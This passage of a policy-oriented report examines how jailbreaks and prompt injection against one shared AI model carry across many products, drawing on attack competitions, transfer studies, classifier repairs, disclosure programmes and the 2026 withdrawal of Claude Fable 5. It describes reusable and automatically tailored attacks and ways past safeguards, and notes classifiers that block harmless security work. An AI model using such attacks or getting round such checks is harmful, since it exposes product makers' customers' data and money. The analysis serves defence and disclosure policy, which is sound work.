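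| | Shop's chatbot | Coding agent | Bank assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it offers someone seeking forbidden help | Answers, perhaps without an account | Answers and code it has already run, through a paid account | Answers, under the person's verified name |
| What an attacker must still do to turn it against others | Find an order that qualifies for a refund | Get hostile text into files the agent reads | Log in as a customer, then reach beyond that customer's account |
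| What a success could cost | A refund, repeated across many shops | The company's secrets, or flawed code that reaches its customers | Other customers' data or money |
| Most useful layer | A refund limit in the order software | Narrow permissions, and a person who reviews code before release | Access limited to the logged-in customer, and confirmation of each payment |

Someone who wants malicious software would choose the coding agent for its quality or the chatbot for its anonymity. They would almost never choose the bank's assistant, because the bank knows who its customers are. A thief might well prefer the bank's assistant, though, since one successful theft could be worth more than a thousand refunds.

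The coding agent is unusual because its user normally owns the files. An employee who jailbreaks it can damage little beyond their own employer's work, which they could do anyway. An outsider would have to hide instructions in something the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A jailbreak of the shared model may make this attack easier, but the outsider still has to get the text into the company's files.

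The bank's risk depends on how its software limits the assistant's access to accounts, which customers can't see. If the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's account, a jailbroken model can't read anyone else's. But if it can open every account and only its instructions restrict it, one successful jailbreak exposes them all. The same jailbreak can therefore do no damage at one bank and expose every customer's data at another, even when both use the same model.

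### Attacks on simulated agents

The evidence on how widely a single attack works across products comes from competitions, laboratory tests and code reviews, so it is better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they have done.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long public competition in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and every model eventually failed in every setting. In one setting, the agent was a medical clerk with the second bank's design. It could open the records of 100 patients, and only its instructions limited it to the current patient.

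Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent read. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The rates for direct attacks are the relevant ones for jailbreaks, but those for hidden instructions suggest that products are most exposed when they both read strangers' text and have powerful tools.

The competition also roughly measured how widely one attack can work across products built on the same model. Zou and colleagues describe an attack that could be reused by changing only the harmful request. It worked in 58% of the settings on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This was one of the most portable attacks in the competition, and most of the others suited only a particular setting and model. The models are also old by now. Still, an attack that works unchanged in a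 third of the products on a model would be enough for a large wave of thefts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 newer models. They attacked only through hidden instructions, and an attack generally counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with tools for jobs such as shopping and finance, and in 2.5% of attempts on coding agents.

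The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, but none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack found easily on a weak open model may therefore be useless against the best-defended hosted one, while an attack found on the best-defended model will probably work on many others. Zou and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry a year earlier. Participants could adapt one another's ideas between models, which may have made attacks look more portable than they were.

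One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. They needed only small changes from one setting to the next, so adapting an attack can take very little work once somebody knows the product. Participants in the competition could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, but a real attacker would have to find this out for each product. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks.

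### One model in 228 real applications

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns a decision, such as a category or a score, instead of text. Programs act on that decision directly. Developers call this kind of model a System One model, and many have used it to screen content or approve actions.

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Nudge the Judge*, inspected 356 popular open-source applications that use Jev and found 228 in which text from an outsider could influence the model's decisions. They ran these applications on their own machines and generated hostile text for each one. In 81.5% of 2,273 tests, the text changed a decision that the program relied on. This is another example of prompt injection, but researchers have rarely tested one model across so many real products.

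Most of that success came from tailoring the attacks. On ten of the applications, the tailored attacks changed decisions in all ten, while each of four general-purpose attack kits changed decisions in only one to three. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the kits, which had to be adapted to a kind of program they weren't made for. Even so, a single attack reused on every application would have failed on most of them.

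Tailoring needed little human labour, because an open model wrote the hostile text and software refined it after each attempt. That puts the cost closer to the $5 in the refund example than to the $150. However, the software could read each application's source code and monitor it as it ran, which a thief attacking a bank's private system can't do. Mass tailoring may therefore become cheap first for open-source products.

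The damage varied much more across applications than the success rate did. Luo and colleagues classed nearly all the changed decisions as potentially unsafe, but 92.5% of those cases amounted to bad information entering the program. Only five cases involved access control and three involved trading, and each group came from a single application. A count of affected products would be a poor measure of the total loss here, because a few products have most of the dangerous powers.

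Replacing Jev would not have removed the problem. The attacks were aimed at Jev, but they still changed between 51% and 67% of decisions on average when replayed on nine general-purpose models.

### What adapted models inherit

An open model can remain vulnerable to jailbreaks after a product maker trains it further on the maker's own material. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight open chat models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters. They made five adapted versions of each, for work such as coding and mathematics, and prepared attacks for 100 harmful requests without sending anything to the version under attack. Depending on the original model, the attacks worked on both it and its adapted versions for 62.6% to 89.0% of requests.

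The worry for a defender is that the attacker can do all the searching on a public copy, so the product maker sees only the finished attack and none of the failed attempts. The attacker does have to know or guess which model the product came from, and each attack in this study served only one harmful request. An older method with the same access to the original model had success rates between 9.4% and 39.6%, so the result also depends heavily on the attacker's skill.

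Attacks usually worked best on descendants of the model used to prepare them, which is good evidence that the descendants inherit its weaknesses. But many attacks prepared on an unrelated model still worked more than 60% of the time. Some of these successes may reflect weaknesses common to all these models, and some may have occurred because the adapted versions refused less. Further training to follow human preferences lowered the success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) also reports inherited weaknesses in merged models, even when developers had safety-trained the merged parts separately.

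Adaptation can also add weaknesses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety evaluation covers one version of a model, and that a few hundred training examples can remove the model's refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines the safety lost in publicly shared adaptations of small open models. Companies may reuse these adaptations without repeating the original safety training, so their products can have the original model's weaknesses and fewer of its refusals.

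In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) tracked 16,977 models whose files could run hidden code or had other security flaws. These flaws are a different problem from jailbreaks but spread by the same paths. Only 22% of the models appeared in any project the researchers could find. However, one small model for judging the tone of text appeared in 449 code repositories, 24 further adaptations and 82 hosted applications, although a security scanner had publicly flagged it.

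### Safeguards that don't depend on the model

If a shop sets its refund limit only in the model's instructions, an attacker who jailbreaks the model may be able to bypass it. Payment software that enforces the limit will refuse a larger refund even if the jailbroken model requests it. Permissions and approvals likewise protect a product from a jailbreak to the extent that something other than the model enforces them.

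Defences that only change how text reaches the model seem much weaker. Luo and colleagues tried seven of them on the ten applications, and the best lowered the rate of changed decisions from 78.7% to 68.9%. Several layers together can do better, but they can still be beaten. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day hacking contest in September 2025 with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several defences in sequence. Some players may have run out of time or interest before reaching it.

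Many products lack checks outside the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, studied 1,359 security flaws in 523 open-source applications built on Jev and similar models. In 172 cases, the application didn't fully enforce its own policy, and in another 78, it carried on when a check failed. For example, one program approved a file deletion after the model's provider returned an error instead of a decision. These flaws show that a product's checks outside the model often have gaps before anybody attacks the model. They can't show what one jailbreak would do, because they come from young products that use many different models.

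The basic difficulty with requiring human approval for agents is that people mostly buy agents to avoid approving each step. One developer knew that an attacker could swap in a different script after the security check had approved the original, but declined to require a person's approval each time. The program's users run large numbers of scripts unattended, and the requirement would have stopped their work.

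Applications can also share their outer layers. Li and colleagues give the example of a software library that reports a low risk score whenever the model fails to answer. Every application that trusts the score would then allow unchecked actions, whichever model it used.

Developers had not effectively fixed 468 of the 1,359 flaws, or about 34%. They had not tried to fix 270 of those 468, and their fixes for the other 198 still left them open to attack.

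## How a fix reaches the products

Each of those flaws belonged to one developer, who could fix it alone. When a shared model is jailbroken, the provider does most of the repair and other companies pass it on. The fix reaches some products within days and never reaches others.

### From the first report to a repair that holds

A fix starts when the provider learns of the jailbreak from its own monitoring, hired testers or outside researchers. Staff then try to reproduce the jailbreak, usually over many attempts, and decide how urgently to fix it.

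If the jailbreak might work on other companies' models, somebody should warn them too. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a public record of one such warning. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws to the companies affected. The two jailbreaks worked with almost identical wording on many services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The notice lists eight services for one jailbreak and seven for the other. The center told five companies on March 6, 2025, 50 days before it published the notice on April 25. It told Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, which left X 17 days to act before publication.

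The notice gives less detail about the repairs. According to its summary, affected companies had sent statements and changed their services, but the only statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which considered the problem an ordinary jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's design. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't list Microsoft among the companies notified. The provider of Copilot's model could perhaps block the jailbreak without Microsoft's help, but only Microsoft could check what anyone had done with it inside Copilot.

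Once a provider has confirmed a jailbreak, it can deploy an interim block while it develops a more lasting fix. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a block. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, to identify software vulnerabilities. A government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model, and within 18 days of the order the company had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards.

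The 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. The UK AI Security Institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest that testers have to try new variations as well as the original prompts to check that a repair holds.

### Blocking a jailbreak from one example

The speed of an interim block depends partly on how many examples of the jailbreak the provider needs. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) found in *Rapid Response* that one can be enough. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write about 1,000 similar ones per kind, and trained a classifier on these and on harmless requests.

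Averaged over three models, attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often after the fix. Altered versions that the classifier had never seen succeeded 93.6% less often. Generating more variants of each example greatly improved the results, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

The new classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than the old one. Peng and colleagues suspect this was partly because they trained it on harmless requests from the same public collection they used to test it. Their method also depends on the provider eventually finding out which conversations were jailbreaks, so attacks that go unnoticed provide no examples for training.

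Providers have since put the idea into production. *Rapid Poison* (2026) lists Anthropic's safeguards among the systems that use it, and warns that attackers can corrupt the training examples so that an updated classifier blocks harmless requests or lets jailbreaks through.

The most detailed account of such a system in use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system updates a small classifier that Sangfor sells to businesses. When the team did this by hand, each new threat took between a few days and a couple of weeks, and they could handle only three or four a month. The automated system takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work per threat. In two months, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over.

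The 16 to 24 hours seem to be counted from when staff confirm a threat, so they leave out the time it takes to notice one. Sangfor's staff still look for new jailbreaks themselves, in customers' complaints, internal tests, research papers and online forums, because automatic detection is unreliable. They then need at least 30 examples, many more than Peng and colleagues used. Some of the 15 threats weren't jailbreaks. One was a new category of harmful request, help with gambling, and Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank noticing that such requests were getting through. Product makers can therefore be an important source of reports, if they have somewhere to send them.

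Sangfor makes half of each batch of about 4,000 training examples harmless so that the classifier doesn't learn to block whole topics. For gambling, the harmless examples include requests for material that discourages it.

### What the different fixes cost

| Fix | How fast it arrives | Cost in wrongly blocked requests | Products it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier at the provider | About a day at best, often weeks | Small for weapons, larger for cybersecurity | Those whose requests pass through it |
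| Account ban | As soon as the provider identifies the account | None for other customers, unless the account is a product maker's | All on that provider's service, until the attacker opens another account |
| Retrained model | With the next release | Depends on the new model's refusals | Those that switch to it |
| Product-side filter | About a day at best, perhaps hours for a simple rule | Small if the product does one narrow job | One |

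How often a classifier wrongly blocks requests depends heavily on its subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's newer classifiers silently on live traffic and found that they would flag 0.05% of it, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. These classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about innocently. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system without finding a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, so fewer wrong blocks need not mean weaker protection.

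Cybersecurity is harder, because programmers look for flaws in their own code every day. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and the June 2026 repair made them flag routine coding and debugging more often. When a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a wrongly blocked programmer gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Anthropic also acknowledges blocking a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet. This inconveniences some of the people who repair other companies' software.

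An account ban is much more precise, but it is little use against someone who reaches the model through other companies' products.

Retraining can remove weaknesses that a classifier only covers up, but customers have to wait for the next release. 0DIN, a company that pays people for jailbreaks, counted 130 working ones on one Anthropic model, 91 on a later release and 11 on the newest in June 2026. Some of the last drop must be because people had less time to find jailbreaks, since 0DIN counted the 11 on the model's first day.

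A product maker can also add a filter without waiting for anybody else. Peng and colleagues tested simple text-matching rules. Given one example of an attack, the rules made attacks of the same kind more than 15 times less likely to work, but they were noticeably worse at catching altered versions. For an airline's assistant, a filter that rejects everything unrelated to flights may be more effective, and hardly any customers would miss what it blocks.

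### The last hundred products

Suppose a jailbreak works in 1,000 products. The provider fixes its hosted model within two days, which protects 700 of them. Another 200 get the fix through clouds and resellers after 14 days. Fifty products run on an old version and take 90 days to move off it, and the remaining 50 run downloaded or adapted copies that nobody fixes within the year. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see where the exposure comes from:

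| Products | Days exposed | Product-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2 | 1,400 | 5% |
| 200 | 14 | 2,800 | 10% |
| 50 | 90 | 4,500 | 17% |
| 50 | 365 | 18,250 | 68% |
| All 1,000 | | 26,950 | 100% |

The last 100 products to get the fix account for 84% of the total exposure. If the provider took one day instead of two, total exposure would fall by less than 3%. Fixing the last 50 copies by day 90 would cut total exposure by half.

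The provider's speed still matters, because product-days don't show how many products are exposed at once. A jailbreak that exposes one product for 1,000 days adds as many product-days as one that exposes 1,000 products for a day, but only the second can cause many products to fail at once. Suppose again that security firms can help 200 companies at a time. The number of exposed products stays above 200 only for the first 14 days. Releasing the hosted fix one day sooner would remove a quarter of the product-days above that limit, while fixing the last 50 copies would remove none of them. The systemic risk is concentrated in the first two weeks, and slow repairs mostly prolong ordinary losses. The early days matter even more because attackers are likely to be busiest soon after they learn of a jailbreak.

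The four groups exist in practice, though nobody has published their sizes. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with its new classifier on July 1, starting with customers of its own platform. The company promised only to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible".

Product makers have reason to keep using an old model version, since a new one may change how their product behaves. The provider can partly protect these products by putting a new classifier in front of the old version, because the classifier is separate from the model. This only helps with the harms the classifier is built to detect. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) reports that three older Claude models with easily bypassed safeguards against sexual content were still available in August 2026, two of them also through Microsoft and Amazon. The researcher who reported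 the weakness had apparently received no real answer.

For downloaded models, *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix closer to an ordinary software patch. The patch is a short sequence of learned numbers that goes in front of every input and steers the model towards the behaviour of a safer one. It adds only 0.003% to the size of Meta's Llama 2. In the paper's tests on toxicity, bias and harmful requests, it improved safety about as much as switching to a better-trained model.

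A patch this small is easy to distribute, but whoever runs a copy of the model still has to install it. A bank that uses an open model for customer service might well install it, but someone who wants help with malware won't. Adapted copies are even harder to patch, because their owners would first have to know which model the copy was based on and then test whether the patch still works after further training.

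### Why the repairs never end

In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's work of 1931, which showed that no finite list of consistent axioms is enough to derive every mathematical truth. If mathematicians add an axiom to cover a missing truth, there are still others that they can't derive from the longer list.

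Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from a later version of the theorem, in which every procedure for checking truths fails on at least one of them. He applies this to AI by treating the guardrails as the checking procedure. For any finite set of rules a provider chooses, some prompt gets around it. The provider can add a rule for that prompt, but the new set is also finite, so the argument applies again.

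The theorem shows only that a working jailbreak prompt exists, which has limited practical significance. A model that testers break in ten minutes and one that would take them a thousand years both have such a prompt. The theorem doesn't establish how much the prompt unlocks or whether it works on a second model. It must also concern guardrails that let useful requests through, because a filter that blocked every request could not be jailbroken.

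The proof also doesn't establish that continuous updating works, since updated guardrails are still finite. Vassilev's case for updating is economic. He wants companies to search constantly for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and limit the damage from those they miss, until finding a new jailbreak costs more than attackers can afford. This is sensible advice even without the argument from Gödel. It is harder to follow for a widely shared model, because attackers can afford to spend more on finding a jailbreak that works on more products.

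### Who is allowed to tell whom

When a jailbreak transfers to another provider's model, that provider can't start a repair until it hears about the jailbreak. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an article for AI Frontiers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method. SpaceXAI gives an e-mail address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

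Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have a point, because an interim block can be quick even if a lasting fix is slow. But a provider can't block a jailbreak quickly if it has no way to receive the report.

Anthropic has several routes, with very different terms. They run through HackerOne, a platform on which companies receive reports of flaws:

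| Programme | What it accepts | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Main bug bounty | Flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure; jailbreaks go to a separate e-mail address | Researchers may report similar flaws to other companies |
| Model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000; a confidentiality agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks |
| Fable 5 cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks, from anyone | No payment or confidentiality agreement; publication after agreeing on timing; other providers may be told |

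Researchers outside the bounty can report jailbreaks to the e-mail address, which appears in the main programme's policy. In that policy, Anthropic also promises to acknowledge submissions within three working days and offers protection from legal action, but it isn't clear that either commitment covers jailbreaks sent by e-mail.

The strictest terms cover some of the most dangerous findings. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* may not discuss any jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether someone who has signed such an agreement may warn another provider. They attribute the freer terms for cyber jailbreaks to government pressure over Fable 5, not to a difference in risk. When Anthropic finds a flaw in another company's software, it aims to share details after 30 days if the flaw is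 serious and 45 if it isn't, or after a patch.

The difference is partly justified, because details of a biological jailbreak could help someone kill a great many people, and a jailbreak is harder to repair completely than most software flaws. These are good reasons to keep the working prompts secret for a long time, but they don't justify preventing a researcher from telling Google that its model has the same weakness.

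Several proposals would put an intermediary between researchers and providers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to get each report to every company it affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and warn all affected providers at the same time. It would also set a limited embargo, a period of secrecy while providers make repairs. Some of what they propose already exists. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about jailbreaks, and in July 2026 researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into the CERT Coordination Center's process.

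*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and authorise any publication. Providers would find a government body harder to ignore than a charity. But the NSA is an intelligence agency and could have its own uses for a working jailbreak, which is a reason not to let it decide alone when the public hears of one. Neither plan offers much to product makers, although only they or their hosts can repair downloaded copies.

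### A jailbreak that may have outlived its fix

Dave Kuszmar, who reported the first of the two jailbreaks in the 2025 notice, published a longer account in IEEE Spectrum. According to a summary by the news service AInauten, his methods worked on nearly all major models. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, dates his account to July 2026 and describes narrower results. It reports that Kuszmar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. The 2025 notice supports the broader claim for the two jailbreaks it covers, as of spring 2025. It doesn't establish that any one jailbreak worked on every leading model in July 2026.

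Kuszmar reported the two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. Shortly before the company's share offering, he tried one again and, by his account, the same prompts still worked. He also complains that Anthropic didn't answer him. The jailbreak he retried has the same name, "Inception", as one the CERT Coordination Center sent to Anthropic in March 2025. If it is the same, the company had about 21 months to fix it, much longer than the July date suggests.

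This is one researcher's account of his own test. The seriousness of his finding depends on which version of Claude he used and how often the prompts worked, since older models stay on sale and a mostly blocked jailbreak can still succeed occasionally. The center also rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. Even so, the dispute would be easy to settle if someone other than Anthropic had re-tested the fix and published a success rate.

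### When to publish

The example of the 1,000 products gives a rough idea of how long secrecy is useful. Publishing a working jailbreak on the first day would expose all of them to anyone who can copy text. Waiting two weeks would leave 100 exposed, and waiting 90 days would leave 50. Waiting longer would not reduce that number within the year, although it would still protect the 50 from attackers who haven't heard of the jailbreak.

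This favours an embargo of weeks or a few months for attacks on products. An attacker seeking help with weapons needs only one unrepaired copy of a capable model, so the case for never publishing those prompts is much stronger.

Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because a skilled attacker may find a jailbreak within hours without reading anyone's report. Keeping the prompts private mainly stops the much larger number of people who could only copy them. If secrecy keeps a product maker from knowing that a jailbreak exists, the maker can't respond by lowering a refund limit or requiring a person's approval before the provider's fix arrives.

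Publicity doesn't guarantee a fix either. If Kuszmar is right, a public notice naming Anthropic didn't produce a lasting one. But researchers who have nowhere to report a jailbreak, or who would have to agree not to mention it, may post it online, which exposes every product before any provider has started on a fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose confidentiality agreements that cover prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. This seems roughly right, but product makers should also hear which models are affected as soon as the provider confirms the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want their clearinghouse to publish how long each model's repairs take, which would replace the invented 2, 14 and 90 days with measured times.

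## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and how jailbreaks are graded

A provider can switch off a hosted model while it works on a fix, which ends the jailbreak in every product that uses the model but also stops those products from working. Anthropic did this to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, under a government order, three days after releasing it. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), this appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline.

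### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, then found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the company promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the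 government crackdown* (2026), Jassy told Bessent that Amazon's researchers had got information from Fable 5 that could be used in cyberattacks.

It isn't clear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Fortune (2026) raised both possibilities on June 14 and cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

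Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ in emphasis but could both be true. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

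The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It was an export control, a rule that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and it applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

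On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operating and defending critical infrastructure. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day.

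### What the jailbreak produced

Anthropic said the jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and previously known. It then tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit code. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, so withdrawing Fable 5 couldn't have kept this help from anyone.

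These tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what they could have obtained. Strong and weak models alike can find easy vulnerabilities, and if these were already public, the models may have learned about them in training. Officials may have worried that the same technique would also get Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that no other model could. Anthropic, which had studied Amazon's report, says the technique exposed no such ability, but it also had the most to lose from a different conclusion.

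The government's case is harder to assess because it never published the order. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics and that, by June 12, the government had given it only verbal evidence. A senior official gave Fox Business one reason for the order, saying that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, the order was partly a response to how Anthropic reacted to the warning, and testing the jailbreak could not have resolved that concern.

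The government may also have had a more urgent reason. According to Fortune, Semafor cited unnamed sources as saying that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This would help explain the 90-minute deadline. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the group could have got the same results from a Chinese model.

Outside assessments of Fable 5's safeguards are favourable, with some qualifications. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement carries some weight because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimated the cost of reliably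 jailbreaking each one. It was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

FAR.AI published these results four weeks after Fable 5 came back, so they may not reflect the safeguards it had in June, but they suggest that the government withdrew one of the better-guarded models on the market. The withdrawal may still have been justified, because a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model can matter more than a large gap in a weaker model's. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, is better than any other model and all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

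Anthropic thinks the jailbreak reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users had already complained that the safeguards were too broad. The new classifier stops over 99% of attempts to use the reported technique but causes more false alarms, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Companies that make coding tools went without the model for 18 days, and its safeguards now interrupt their work more often.

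### The response stopped the products

The withdrawal stopped every product that depended on Fable 5, all on the same evening, because they shared the model. It was a response to a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, was narrow and gave attackers almost nothing new. The jailbreak itself isn't known to have stopped any product.

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That probably refers to everyone who could have used it, since few can have come to rely on it in three days. Nobody seems to have published how many products broke or how much money their makers lost. The losses were probably modest, because few companies rebuild a product around a new model in its first week. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so companies that had switched from Opus 4.8 on Tuesday could switch back on Friday. Others could use GPT-5.5 or an open model if their software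 supported it, but there is no good evidence of how many did.

Losing access was harder for the partners using Mythos 5, because they had been using it to defend computer systems and no public model matched it. A measure intended to prevent cyberattacks therefore also took a tool away from defenders. Some American organisations waited two weeks to get it back. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to its other partners, including foreign ones.

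The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have done much more damage. Users would have had time to build systems that depended on it, and some would have removed the code that let them use other models.

A product maker's own safeguards don't help when a model is withdrawn. Payment software that enforces a refund limit can contain a jailbroken refund agent, but it can't keep the agent working without the model. A withdrawal therefore affects every product built on the model, while a jailbreak affects only the products whose other safeguards fail to stop it.

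Withdrawals can also be correlated across providers. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new deployments of frontier models, because every provider's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the factual part of its argument is strong, because the UK AI Security Institute had found *universal* jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. If a regulator withdrew every model with a known narrow jailbreak, a market with ten models could lose all ten, even if no jailbreak transferred between them. The rule would make the correlation ρ close to 1, and spreading products across providers would offer hardly any protection.

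The best-known failure of this kind outside AI was on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. No attacker was involved. As with the withdrawal of Fable 5, a measure meant to protect customers stopped their systems all at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff then had to repair many of the machines by hand. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 centrally, which is much easier than repairing crashed computers.

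### When switching off is worth it

Whether a provider should withdraw a model depends on how many products use it, though in a slightly surprising way. Suppose N products use the model, and each loses d a day, on average, while it is off. If the model stays on, attackers steal an average of a per day from each product. They also use the model for forbidden help that does harm F per day, counting only harm they couldn't have done with other tools. If the withdrawal prevents both kinds of harm, it is worthwhile when

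F + aN > dN

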